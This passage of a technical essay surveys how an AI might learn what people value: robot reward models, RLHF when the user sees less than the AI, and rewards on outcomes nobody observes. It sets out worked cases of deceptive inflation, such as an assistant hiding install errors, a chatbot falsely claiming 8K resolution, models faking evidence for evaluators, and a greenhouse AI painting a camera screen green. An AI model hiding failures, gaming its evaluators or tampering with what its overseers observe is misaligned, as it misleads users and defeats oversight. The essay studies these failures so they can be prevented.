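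Average scores can hide large differences between robots, though. *RoboReward* tested 22 vision-language models and found that their accuracy varied widely across bodies, scenes and camera angles. In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models to see which abilities carry over to a different robot. They recorded 35 two-armed tasks, 15 of them simulated, on a standard robot and again on a different one. Their success score is the percentage of pairs in which a model rates a successful attempt above an unsuccessful one. Their history score is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between a model's ratings and the order of events in long tasks. Similar-looking scenes recur in these tasks, so a model may need to remember what has already happened.

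| Model | Success, standard robot | Success, other robot | History, standard robot | History, other robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 90.0 | 91.5 | 90.5 | 81.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4 | 90.3 | 89.8 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.6 | 89.0 | 52.2 | 40.4 |
| ProcVLM-2B | 83.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 | 14.9 |

All four models recognize success about equally well on both robots but track earlier progress less well on the second. The first three had no special training on the standard robot, so their results compare two robots but do not show that either was new to them. ProcVLM-2B, a small model built for robots, provides a more direct test of transfer because it had adapted to each task with one demonstration on the standard robot. Its ability to tell the right instruction from those for other tasks also fell on the second robot, from 59.7 to 48.5 percent.

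### What a camera can check

Some of the models' errors have little to do with the robot's body. Liu and colleagues also recorded robots making a mistake and then leaving it, repairing it, or trying and failing to repair it. A model passed if its ratings moved in the right direction at every stage, for instance falling again after a failed repair. Even on the standard robots, no model passed in more than 39 percent of cases. Several tended to raise their ratings when a robot began a repair and then did not lower them when the repair failed.

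In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three somewhat older reward models with people's judgments of the same attempts. The models agreed with people on 72 to 77 percent of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62 percent for using tools, where guessing would give 50. In one example, a robot was told to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept raising their scores. Tian and colleagues attribute the models' poor judgment to a shortage of recorded failures, since robot datasets mostly contain successes. Liang and colleagues' results support this explanation, as their model's ordering score was 0.54 without failed attempts in the training data and 0.64 with them.

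Researchers could find these errors because the tasks are short and anyone watching can see whether the lid hit the bowl. The methods also rely on results being visible soon after the robot acts. Apart from Gupta and colleagues' first experiments, every learned reward so far is a function of camera pictures, so two situations that look the same on video get the same score. Suppose a robot learns to care for plants from videos of Alice, then floods one. The plant can look healthy for days after its roots drown, so a reward that compares the last frame with a healthy plant would count the flooding as a success. A researcher who checked the plant after a minute would make the same mistake. Some outcomes, such as the number of people suffering from malaria, can't be judged from a last frame at all.

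The experiments also leave out most of what a utility function is for. The researchers choose the task, and the model estimates how much of it is done. On a progress scale from 0 to 1, folding a cloth and putting out a fire both end at 1, so a robot can't use the scale to decide which to do first. The identifiability problem remains, because a video of Alice watering fits both the plant reward and the soil reward, even if the robot matches her movements to its own perfectly.

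### Using the reward as the observation

In *Reward as Observation*, Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026) transfer a policy between two environments. They assume that the environments have the same states, actions, dynamics and reward function, but that their observations may have nothing in common. A policy that takes camera pictures as input is useless if the new environment supplies different observations. Byrd and colleagues therefore train a policy whose only input is the history of its own actions and rewards. These mean the same thing in both environments, so the policy needs no translation.

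The simplest case is a point on a line, with a reward equal to minus its distance from zero. If the reward is −3, the agent is at 3 or −3. If it moves one unit to the right and the reward becomes −2, it must have started at −3 and is now at −2. More dimensions require more of these test moves. In experiments with a moving point, the policy earned 98.73 percent of the best possible reward in one dimension, 85.96 percent in five and 57.18 percent in six. A policy given the point's position stayed above 99 percent throughout.

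The same approach let a policy trained on a top-down racing game drive in a 3D version without retraining. It can also work when the reward must be estimated from images. In a pole-balancing task, Byrd and colleagues used 100,000 samples to train one network to estimate the reward from an image and another to estimate the full state. The policy that used estimated rewards scored 736, compared with 836 when it received the true reward. The policy that used estimated states scored 189, no better than acting at random. All the tests were in simulation.

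This would be useful for the greenhouse AI after a change of sensors, provided its actions stayed the same. But the method also assumes that the AI already has a reward it can measure or estimate in its own situation, which is what the transfer from Alice is supposed to provide. The reward must also help distinguish one state from another. One point for each day the plant is alive would not be enough, because the AI would get the same reward for dry soil as for moist soil until the day the plant died.

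## Learning from a user who sees less than the AI

Most AI companies learn what people want through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the AI then trains to score well with the reward model. RLHF may not fully avoid the transfer problem. Alice can judge what the AI does without having a utility function over valve settings, but she can only judge what she sees, and an AI agent may run commands, read web pages and edit files without showing her.

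### Rating what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a user in this position. The AI and the user share a set of world states with a reward defined on it. Adding up the rewards along a sequence of states s gives its return, G(s). The AI sees the states, but the user sees only a sequence of observations o, and has a belief B(s | o) about which states lie behind it. The user values what they see at the return they expect,

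(BG)(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

where the sum runs over all state sequences. They prefer o to o′ with probability

σ(β · [(BG)(o) − (BG)(o′)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This is the Boltzmann model again, for a choice between two options.

BG is a conditional expectation, like the U′ that scored a history by what it indicates. When the AI computed U′ from its own history, it gained nothing by painting the screen, because that history recorded that it had painted the screen. But Alice doesn't know that the picture is painted, so painting raises her estimate and gives an AI that learns from her ratings a reason to paint.

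Standard RLHF assumes that the user sees everything. Suppose each state sequence s always produces the same observations, O(s). With unlimited data, RLHF then learns the function

G_obs(s) = (BG)(O(s))

up to a constant. The AI therefore maximizes J_obs, the average of G_obs under its policy, instead of J, the average of G. The two would be equal if the user knew the AI's policy and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, but a user who could do that would hardly need to look at the results.

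### Hidden error messages

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, the software package from the earlier example of a shortened list. The user sees only a log. The assistant can run the CUDA installation normally or in a way that keeps any error message out of the log.

The drivers are worth 1 point and CUDA another 10. A failed attempt loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses 1 more. The installation succeeds half the time. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1, or to have hidden a failure, for a return of −5. The user therefore values such a log at the average, −2.

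| After installing the drivers | True average, J | User's average estimate, J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA, log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

A visible failure has a return of −4, so the expected return of normal logging is the average of 11 and −4. The expected return of hiding errors is the average of 11 and −5, but the user believes it is the average of 11 and −2. RLHF therefore selects the policy that hides errors. It would stop doing so only if the user assigned a probability above 5/6 to a silent log hiding a failure.

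Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. To define it, they split the user's error into two parts:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

E⁺ is the overestimation error and E⁻ is the underestimation error. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its average E⁺ and its J_obs are both higher, regardless of what the AI intends. Hiding errors raises the average E⁺ from 0 to 1.5 and J_obs from 3.5 to 4.5.

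The AI can also mislead the user without hiding anything. In another example, the assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library that produces no message when it installs successfully. If the user is 90 percent sure that no message means success, RLHF trains the assistant to stop after Python, leaving the user to believe that NumPy was probably installed too. The user then overestimates the return by 4.5 points.

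A user can also be too suspicious. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, and that the user is 90 percent sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the user values it at −4.4. Trying CUDA with normal logging is worth −2.5, and the user values it correctly. RLHF therefore selects an attempt that will probably fail, just to show the user that the assistant isn't hiding a failure. This is called overjustification. The policy has a lower average E⁻ than the reference policy, but also a lower true return. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an hour-long weekly meeting on last week's work when fifteen minutes would be enough, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

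They prove that, with deterministic observations, deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only ways for RLHF to go wrong in this model. By definition, G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻. If RLHF prefers some policy to the truly best one, that policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its gap J_obs − J is larger than the best policy's. It must therefore have a higher average E⁺ (deceptive inflation), a lower average E⁻ (overjustification), or both.

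Here the AI has learned the wrong reward, whereas observation interference could be worthwhile even for an AI that had the user's exact reward.

### What feedback cannot determine

The problem arises partly because standard RLHF interprets the ratings incorrectly. Suppose the designers know exactly what Alice believes after each observation and correct for it. The ratings then determine BG up to a constant, and the AI has to infer G from BG.

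To see whether it can, take three things the AI might do in the greenhouse. It can open the valve halfway and leave the screen alone, open it fully and paint the screen green, or keep it shut and leave the screen alone. The plant lives only in the first case. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that an unpainted picture is always right. Alice sees the same green screen in the first two cases, and her beliefs are:

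| Alice sees | Half open, unpainted | Fully open, painted | Shut, unpainted |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| brown | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This table is the matrix B. Alice's returns for the three behaviours are G = (1, 0, 0). Multiplying each row of B by G gives her estimates, 0.9 for green and 0 for brown.

For D = (1, −9, 0), the green row gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, and the brown row also gives 0. Adding any multiple of D to G therefore leaves all of Alice's estimates, and so all of her feedback, unchanged. For example, G − 0.2D = (0.8, 1.8, 0), and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.8 is again 0.9. An AI that settled on these returns would fit Alice's feedback perfectly, but it would drown the plant and paint the screen.

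The kernel of B is the set of all D with BD = 0. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function fits the feedback if and only if it has the form G + D + c, where c is a constant, D is in the kernel, and some reward on states could produce D as its return function. They call the set of such D the ambiguity. More ratings of the same kind don't reduce it. The soil reward and the plant reward were hard to tell apart because Alice never flooded the soil. Here she does rate the flooded plant, but she cannot tell that she is rating it.

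The CUDA example has the same flaw. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden errors. If the user thinks both cases are equally likely, feedback determines only the average value of the two successes. Rewards of 5 for a success with normal logging and 15 for a success with errors hidden fit the feedback as well as 10 for both. But with rewards of 5 and 15, hiding errors is worth 5.5 and normal logging only 1.

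Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of their examples, using a simulated user whose beliefs were given to the algorithm. Standard RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four. The corrected method chose the best policy in three. In the fourth, shown in the table of returns above, the assistant still hid its errors. They attribute one of the three successes to luck because, according to the theory, the feedback was ambiguous there too.

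### Features that the user cares about

In the greenhouse, the AI had to consider returns like (0.8, 1.8, 0) because it treated the value of each behaviour as a separate unknown. If it knew that Alice cares only about whether the plant is alive, it could rule out these returns, because they give a flooded plant and a dried-out plant different values.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, build a theory on this idea. A person watching a complicated system doesn't have beliefs about its complete state, only about the features that matter to them. The user's ontology gives each behaviour s a list of feature values λ(s). Their values are a list of weights v, one for each feature, and the return is the weighted sum

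G(s) = λ(s) · v

After seeing o, the user expects feature values ε(o) and rates what they saw at ε(o) · v. If the lists λ(s) are the rows of a matrix Λ and the lists ε(o) are the rows of a matrix E, the true returns are Λv and the user's estimates are Ev. Λ and E together make up a belief model.

For Alice, let the features be "alive" and "dead". The half-open valve has features (1, 0), and the other two behaviours have (0, 1). A green screen gives her the expectations (0.9, 0.1), and a brown one (0, 1). From her estimates the AI gets two equations:

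0.9 · v_alive + 0.1 · v_dead = 0.9

v_dead = 0

The only solution is v = (1, 0). The AI now gives the flooded plant a return of 0 and the living one a return of 1, although Alice rated both the same. It has applied the values it learned from cases Alice could judge to one that she was unable to judge.

This removes the ambiguity whenever the belief model is complete, meaning that any change v in the weights that leaves the user's estimates unchanged (Ev = 0) also leaves the true returns unchanged (Λv = 0). If Alice only ever saw green screens, her belief model would be incomplete, because one equation can't determine two weights.

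The AI can tolerate small errors in its model of the user's beliefs. If it thinks that she trusts a green screen at 0.85 when she trusts it at 0.9, it values a living plant at about 1.06 instead of 1. More generally, Lang and colleagues prove for their belief matrix that if there is no ambiguity and the error in the assumed beliefs is small enough, the error in the inferred returns is at most proportional to it. But the constant of proportionality can be large, especially if different observations leave the user with nearly the same beliefs.

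### Covering a belief model that nobody knows

Nobody can write down Λ and E for a real person. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a substitute model, with its own features and its own matrices Λ̂ and Ê, is good enough. They say that it covers the user's model if, for any weights v that the user might have, there are weights v̂ with

Λ̂v̂ = Λv and Êv̂ = Ev

so that the substitute can reproduce both the true returns and the user's estimates. Their Theorem 3.2 says that if the substitute covers the user's model and is complete, feedback determines the true returns. To see why, take the weights v̂ that covering provides, and suppose that the AI finds other weights ŵ that also fit the feedback. Then Ê(ŵ − v̂) = 0. Completeness gives Λ̂(ŵ − v̂) = 0, so ŵ produces the same returns as v̂, and these are the true ones. The AI never has to find out which features the user has in mind.

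Theorem 3.5 gives a way to get covering. Suppose there is a matrix T that turns the substitute's features into the user's:

λ(s) = Tλ̂(s) for every behaviour, and ε(o) = Tε̂(o) for every observation

Lang and Forré call T a linear ontology translation, and the second condition makes it compatible with the user's beliefs. Covering follows if we set v̂ = Tᵀv, where Tᵀ is T with its rows and columns exchanged. Unlike de Blanc's method for matching two world models, this one requires only that T exist, so nobody has to find it.

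Suppose the AI describes the greenhouse with three features, "alive", "drowned" and "dried out". Alice's "dead" is the sum of the last two, so a translation exists and the AI's model covers hers, but it isn't complete. In the AI's terms, her expectations are (0.9, 0.1, 0) after green and (0, 0, 1) after brown, so the weights (1, −9, 0) again leave both estimates at zero. Finer features make covering easier but completeness harder. More varied observations can restore completeness. For example, if Alice sometimes sees a puddle on the floor as well as a green screen, and then thinks the plant has probably drowned, her expectations are (0.2, 0.8, 0) and her ratings determine all three weights.

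Knowing something general about the user's values can also help. Lang and Forré give an example in a gridworld, a simple world made of squares, where a symmetry leaves the user's features and rewards unchanged. A greenhouse version might have two benches and a camera that shows Alice only the left one. If each combination of bench and plant condition had its own value, her ratings could not distinguish the value of a living plant on the right from that of a dead one. But if the AI knows that Alice values plants the same way on both benches, it needs only the features "alive" and "dead", and her ratings of the left bench determine both weights. The AI can then look after plants on the right bench, even though Alice has never seen one there.

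For realistic cases, Lang and Forré propose taking the substitute from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. When the model is given a full record of what an AI did, its internal activity, a long list of numbers, could serve as λ̂(s). When it is given only what the user saw, its internal activity could represent what the user probably believes and serve as ε̂(o). A designer would fit the weights to the user's feedback using ε̂(o), then score the AI's behaviour using λ̂(s).

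The proposal is untested. It assumes that the user's concepts are linear functions of the foundation model's internal features, both for the behaviour itself and for the user's beliefs about it. This is plausible for "alive", but much less certain for behaviour that people find hard to understand. Completeness may be the more serious obstacle, because the user's ratings may not determine the weights. If a model has 5,000 internal features and the user rates 1,000 different observations, the weights can change in at least 4,000 independent directions without changing any rating. Choosing among these weights would require some preference for simple ones. An AI trained on the resulting reward will also look for behaviour where the model is wrong about the user's beliefs.

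### Training on people who can't check the work

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that the basic problem arises with real people. In the study, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long texts. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program and could run their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

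After training, people approved of more outputs, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setup, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. When the output was wrong, this is how often people accepted it:

| Task and reward used in training | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
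| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model had learned to invent convincing evidence, and to write tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed other tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the outputs improved and wrong ones misled people far less often, so the imperfect rewards were probably the cause. For programming, they had used a stand-in reward designed to resemble the students' habits, but it agreed with the students' judgments almost as well as the students agreed with each other.

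These evaluators had the whole text or program in front of them and lacked only time. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tests a case closer to the theory, in which the AI has facts that the user can't see. A chatbot advises a shopper who can buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot sees a table of the products' features, while the shopper has to ask the chatbot about them. A purchase scores −1 if the product doesn't meet the shopper's requirement. If it does, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scores 0.

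One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the conversation. In the other version, a language model first simulated what would happen after the purchase, and the rating took this into account. The same language model played the shopper and gave the ratings in both versions. Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 real people, who rated the service twice, before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

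| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots at first, so a company that tracked only immediate satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer either. But the first chatbot left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. For instance, it had learned to say that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't, which is a form of deceptive inflation.

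Hindsight helps because it gives the rater an observation that separates good advice from bad. In the greenhouse, it would mean asking Alice for her rating after she has visited the plant. Liang and colleagues argue that even outcomes simulated by the AI's own world model can work, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the AI told the user, because the AI then can't improve its rating by making false promises. But somebody still has to make sure the simulation covers what matters. If it ended before the roots rotted, a fully open valve would get a good rating. The chatbots were also small models, and the people in the study tested them but didn't train them.

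### Weak judges and strong models

By 2026, much of the feedback used to train AI models came from AI judges instead of people. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the judge is weaker than the model it trains. The researchers trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge saw the written solution but not the model's private reasoning, and the reward was the share of eight judge votes that accepted the answer. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement, not for the reward.

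The reward kept rising during training, but accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. The judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. Nobody could have told when to stop training without known answers.

Kenton and colleagues then had the same model also act as a critic, which argued against each solution before the judge voted and received a higher reward the fewer votes the solution got. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level, and the judge remained reliable for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so adding the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but another round of debate made up for this.

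The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, critics wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. A 150-word limit prevented this, but it also kept critics from explaining complicated objections. The critic also saw only what the judge saw, so it could help by noticing mistakes but not by revealing hidden facts. A critic that saw only Alice's screen could not know that the picture was painted. It would need the records of the valve and the screen.

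*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that AI judges do worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. It proposes peer prediction, a family of methods from economics that reward an answer for what it reveals about other participants' answers, so nobody has to know the truth. Rewarding an 8-billion-parameter model this way restored most of the truthfulness it had lost when earlier training made it deceptive, even when a model with only 0.135 billion parameters computed the reward. When used for evaluation, peer prediction resisted deception better as the gap in ability between the judge and the models it evaluated grew, including when the models were more than 100 times the judge's size. But the method depends on several participants having information about the same question, so it can't expose what an AI did to the valve and the screen's controls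 if only that AI can see them.

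## Rewards on states that the agent never observes

An AI can learn from ratings only about outcomes that somebody can tell apart, but people also care about results they may never see. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) gives the example of someone in Dominica who donates money to save a life in Africa and does not see the result at the time, if ever. Kosoy develops a form of reinforcement learning for such goals. The agent never receives its reward as an input, but it can estimate the reward at any moment by doing an experiment, though the experiment may have significant downsides.

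Some rewards on the hidden states of a POMDP are impossible to learn, even though a POMDP with this kind of reward looks like the right model for goals such as "1 for a living plant".

### A lamp that nobody can see

Kosoy's counterexample has three states, two actions and a single observation, which the agent receives whatever it does. The starting state is worth 1/2, and the other two are worth 1 and 0. For a concrete version, take a lamp in a sealed room and a remote control with two unmarked buttons. One button turns the lamp on and the other turns it off. The agent wants the lamp on and can't see it, so it has two hypotheses:

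| Hypothesis | Left button | Right button |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp on, reward 1 | lamp off, reward 0 |
| 2 | lamp off, reward 0 | lamp on, reward 1 |

Learning theorists measure how well an agent learns by its regret, which is the expected utility of a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start, minus the agent's own expected utility. Bayesian regret is the average of this difference over the agent's prior. Utility here is (1 − γ) times the sum of the discounted rewards, so it always lies between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the time an agent spends finding out which environment it is in lowers its utility less. A class of environments is learnable if regret goes to zero in this limit.

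An agent that knows what each button does gets 1/2 at the start and 1 at every later step, for a utility of (1 + γ)/2. An agent that thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely expects 1/2 at every step, whichever button it presses, so its expected utility is 1/2. Its regret is therefore γ/2, which is 0.495 at γ = 0.99 and approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1.

The obstacle to learning here is a lack of evidence. The usual obstacle is a trap, a mistake that the agent can't undo, but there are no traps here because the correct button turns the lamp on at any time.

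The function U′ from earlier does not reveal this failure. It assigns 1/2 per step to every history, including the reference agent's, so the regret is zero even if the lamp stays off forever.

Kosoy argues that "on" and "off" are only labels in the model, with no observable difference between them. The donor's case is different because somebody could check whether people in Africa are alive. Kosoy compares the unlearnable reward to valuing the condition of a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world behaves exactly the same whatever that condition is.

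### States defined by their consequences

The proposed repair attaches rewards to instrumental states. An instrumental state consists of predictions about what the agent would observe, for everything it might do. The definition is recursive, starting with a single instrumental state for zero time steps. An instrumental state for n + 1 steps gives a probability distribution over observations for each action, and an instrumental state for the remaining n steps for each observation that can follow that action. Continuing without end gives the set IS_ω, which is the set of all possible environments for that agent.

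Suppose Alice's plant survives a day only if she waters it, and she looks at the screen every evening. An instrumental state for one day ahead consists of the probability of a green picture if she waters and the probability if she waits. The possible states form a square. A living plant corresponds to the point (0.9, 0.2) and a dead one to (0.2, 0.2). If she thinks the two are equally likely, her predictions are (0.55, 0.2), halfway between. In the sealed room, by contrast, "on" and "off" are the same instrumental state, so they can't have different rewards.

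An instrumental reward function is a continuous function R from IS_ω to the real numbers that is also affine, meaning that

R(pθ + (1 − p)θ′) = p · R(θ) + (1 − p) · R(θ′)

for any two states θ and θ′ and any probability p. The reason for this condition is that no experiment can distinguish a blend of two instrumental states from a lottery between them, and expected utility theory values a lottery at its average.

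Kosoy proves that instrumental reward functions are exactly the ones an agent can estimate by experiment. An experiment here is a policy that is certain to stop eventually in every environment, together with a bounded score for the history it produces. The average score of any experiment is an instrumental reward function. Conversely, every instrumental reward function with values between 0 and 1 is the average score of some experiment whose scores lie between −2 and 2.

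Alice can test her plant by watering it and looking at the screen. If a green picture scores 8/7 and a brown one −2/7, the average score is 1 for a living plant and 0 for a dead one. The result describes the plant's condition when the test began, which matters because a test can change what it measures. In Kosoy's example, an agent that makes paperclips uses levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box. Opening a shutter shows the metal but also makes the machinery ruin the metal's shape. The agent has to open the shutter occasionally to learn, but must keep it closed most of the time to have any paperclips.

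### A bound on regret

Kosoy proves that regret goes to zero for rewards of this kind in a simplified setting, where the agent sees the state at every step but doesn't know the transition probabilities. Since the reward depends on what would happen next, the agent doesn't know the reward either. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can see which balls are gold, but it must weigh some to find out whether gold is heavier.

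The theorem assumes finite sets of states and actions, a prior over a closed set of transition rules, and a reward between 0 and 1 that is continuous and affine in the instrumental state (it may also depend on the visible state). There must be an experiment that estimates the reward without bias, with scores between 0 and 1. Two further quantities must be finite for the bound to mean anything:

- t_est, the longest time that the experiment takes on average, over all starting states and environments.
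- τ, the most total reward that a patient agent can lose by starting in the worst state instead of the best one. It is infinite if there are traps.

Finally, D₁ and D₂ are two measures of dimension, which describe how rich the set of possible reward functions is. Then there is a constant C, the same for all such problems, and a family of policies whose Bayesian regret satisfies, in the limit as γ approaches 1,

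regret ≤ C · ∛[(τ + t_est)(D₁ + 1)(D₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))]

The bound depends on γ through the cube root of (1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)), which is about 0.36 at γ = 0.99, 0.10 at γ = 0.9999 and 0.02 at γ = 0.999999. Looking a hundred times further ahead therefore reduces the bound by a factor of about four. When the agent perceives its reward directly, the corresponding bound has a square root instead of the cube root, so it falls faster as γ approaches 1.

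In the policies used in the proof, the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, runs the reward experiment, updates its beliefs and draws again. The random draws ensure that it keeps trying every hypothesis that is still plausible.

The bound applies only in narrow cases. It doesn't cover POMDPs with hidden states, which Kosoy left to later work, so it doesn't apply to a plant that Alice sees only through noisy pictures. It also assumes there are no traps, such as the plant's death, which can't be undone. The formula gives only the leading term for very patient agents. A second term shrinks faster, but it depends on the size of the set of transition rules, which Kosoy notes may be exponentially large in realistic models.

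### Rewards that are visible only sometimes

In a more practical line of research, the environment still produces a numerical reward at every step, but the agent sees it only on some steps. This model is called a monitored Markov decision process, or monitored MDP. Besides acting on the environment, the agent may be able to act on a monitor, which determines whether it sees the reward. The reward counts towards the agent's total whether or not the agent sees it.

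Many learning algorithms explore optimistically, treating an untried action as good until its results show otherwise. This works when every action reveals its reward, because a disappointing reward corrects the assumption. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) show in *Beyond Optimism* that optimism can lead to bad behaviour when some rewards are invisible.

Suppose that the greenhouse AI gets a fresh seedling every morning, so that no mistake is permanent. It can call Alice in the evening to inspect the seedling, which reduces its total reward by 0.1, and it learns its reward only if it calls her. It already knows that the half-open valve earns 0.9 on average. It has never tried the fully open valve, so it optimistically assumes a reward of 1. It therefore expects a total of 1 if it opens the valve fully and doesn't call her, and 0.9 if it opens the valve fully and calls her. So it drowns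 a seedling every day without calling her, and never learns that its reward is 0. To avoid this, an agent needs a reason to observe its reward that doesn't depend on expecting the reward to be high.

Accepting a fixed penalty to see the reward immediately is a special case of Kosoy's framework, which allows experiments of any kind and length. But a monitored MDP is easier to build because the designer doesn't have to express the reward in terms of predictions, and Alice only has to come when the agent calls her.

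If the user can never inspect some outcomes, the AI must guess their rewards from those she has inspected. Suppose she gave a reward of 0 to a seedling in soil with a moisture reading of 1, and a reward of 1 to a seedling at a reading of 5. A straight line through these points over-generalizes, predicting a reward of 2 at a reading of 9, where the roots rot. A curve that peaks at 5 fits the ratings equally well and predicts 0 at a reading of 9. A cautious AI could keep both models and judge each action by the lower prediction, so it would hold the soil at 5, where both models predict a reward of 1. The drawback is that the same rule would keep the AI away from a new fertilizer that happened to be excellent.

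Like RLHF, the monitored MDP relies on the person who evaluates the results to transfer the utility function, and it has the same weakness when that person sees less than the AI.

### Independent of the ontology, dependent on the interface

Instrumental rewards completely solve one part of the transfer problem. In any POMDP with the agent's actions and observations, each hidden state implies a set of predictions and so corresponds to an instrumental state. If I_T(s) is the instrumental state for hidden state s under transition rule T, the reward of s is R(I_T(s)). The agent can replace its model of the greenhouse with a completely different one, and the reward applies immediately, without the kind of search for matching states that de Blanc uses.

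However, the definition begins by fixing the sets A and O. For one day ahead, Alice's instrumental states have two coordinates. The AI has six actions and ten possible readings, so its instrumental states have 6 × 9 = 54 coordinates. Alice's reward is a function on her own instrumental states, so it assigns no value to the AI's. The value no longer depends on what the agent has observed, but it does depend on what the agent could do and observe, which differs between Alice and the AI.

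The AI could still use Alice's reward if its world model included her. For every state in that model, it could work out what she would see if she watered the plant or waited, and apply R to the result. Someone would have to tell the AI which events in its model are Alice's actions and which are her observations, but not which arrangements of matter count as a living plant. This requires specifying less than a full translation of her concepts would, although it raises the question of where a person's inputs begin.

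Such an AI would have a reason to interfere with Alice's tests. Her reward could be based on either of two experiments. In the first, she waters the plant and scores the picture as before. The second measures how much difference watering makes, so she tosses a coin to decide whether to water or wait. A green picture then scores 20/7 after watering and −20/7 after waiting, and a brown one scores 0.

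| Greenhouse | Green if she waters | Green if she waits | Reward: water and look | Reward: effect of watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living plant | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dead plant | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Screen always painted green | 1 | 1 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Dead plant, screen painted after each watering | 1 | 0.2 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

The second reward is harder to game, but its experiment kills a living plant half the time. And an AI that paints the screen at the right moments still scores higher than one that keeps the plant alive.

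A better experiment can't fully solve this. If the AI paints the dead plant's screen after seven out of eight waterings, chosen at random, the probability of a green picture is 0.9 after watering and 0.2 after waiting, the same as with a living plant. If the AI kept up the imitation in every later test, Alice would be in the same instrumental state as with a living plant, and every instrumental reward assigns the same value to the same state. A perfect experience machine is therefore as good as the real thing under any instrumental reward. The objection that a difference doesn't matter if no one could ever detect it doesn't apply here, because the AI can detect this difference and Alice would mind if she were told.

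The table also shows how hard it is to specify an instrumental reward. Alice would naturally begin with her own two-state model, in which "alive" is worth 1 and "dead" is worth 0. Both rewards agree with this model and differ only on situations it leaves out. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers choosing the extension that can be written as the shortest computer program. That would probably favour "water and look", which rewards a permanently painted screen.

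Sometimes no extension exists. Suppose that her model also has a state "wilting" that leads to the same predictions, now and at all later times, as an even chance of "alive" and "dead". An extension then exists only if the reward of "wilting" is 0.5, whatever she thinks about wilting plants. Kosoy doubts that de Blanc's translation between models respects constraints of this kind.

### What happens after a shutdown

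Defining rewards by future observations creates a further problem when there are no future observations. If an agent's death is modeled as a special observation that repeats forever, death is a single instrumental state and has a single reward. For the greenhouse AI, being unplugged would have the same value whether the plant then lived or died. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its own body. The robot should do so if the person will survive, but it can't assign a higher value to that outcome than to being destroyed without saving the person.

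Kosoy suggests adding an advisor. In delegative reinforcement learning, an agent can hand control to an advisor who knows which actions are traps. States after the agent's death could then have arbitrary rewards, and the agent would use the advisor's choices as evidence about those rewards. If the advisor acted to shut the agent down, and some admissible reward function supported this, the agent would help. Kosoy expects that one could prove a regret bound for this design, but the essay does not include a proof.

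The solution again assumes a common interface. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* describes a related design in which an AI must not make things worse than the user would expect to make them by acting alone. The user and the AI share a single set of input and output channels, and the AI decides who controls them at each moment. Alice could advise a greenhouse AI this way if they both used the valve. If she can only water by hand, her choices don't show the AI which valve settings are traps.

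### Hidden rewards

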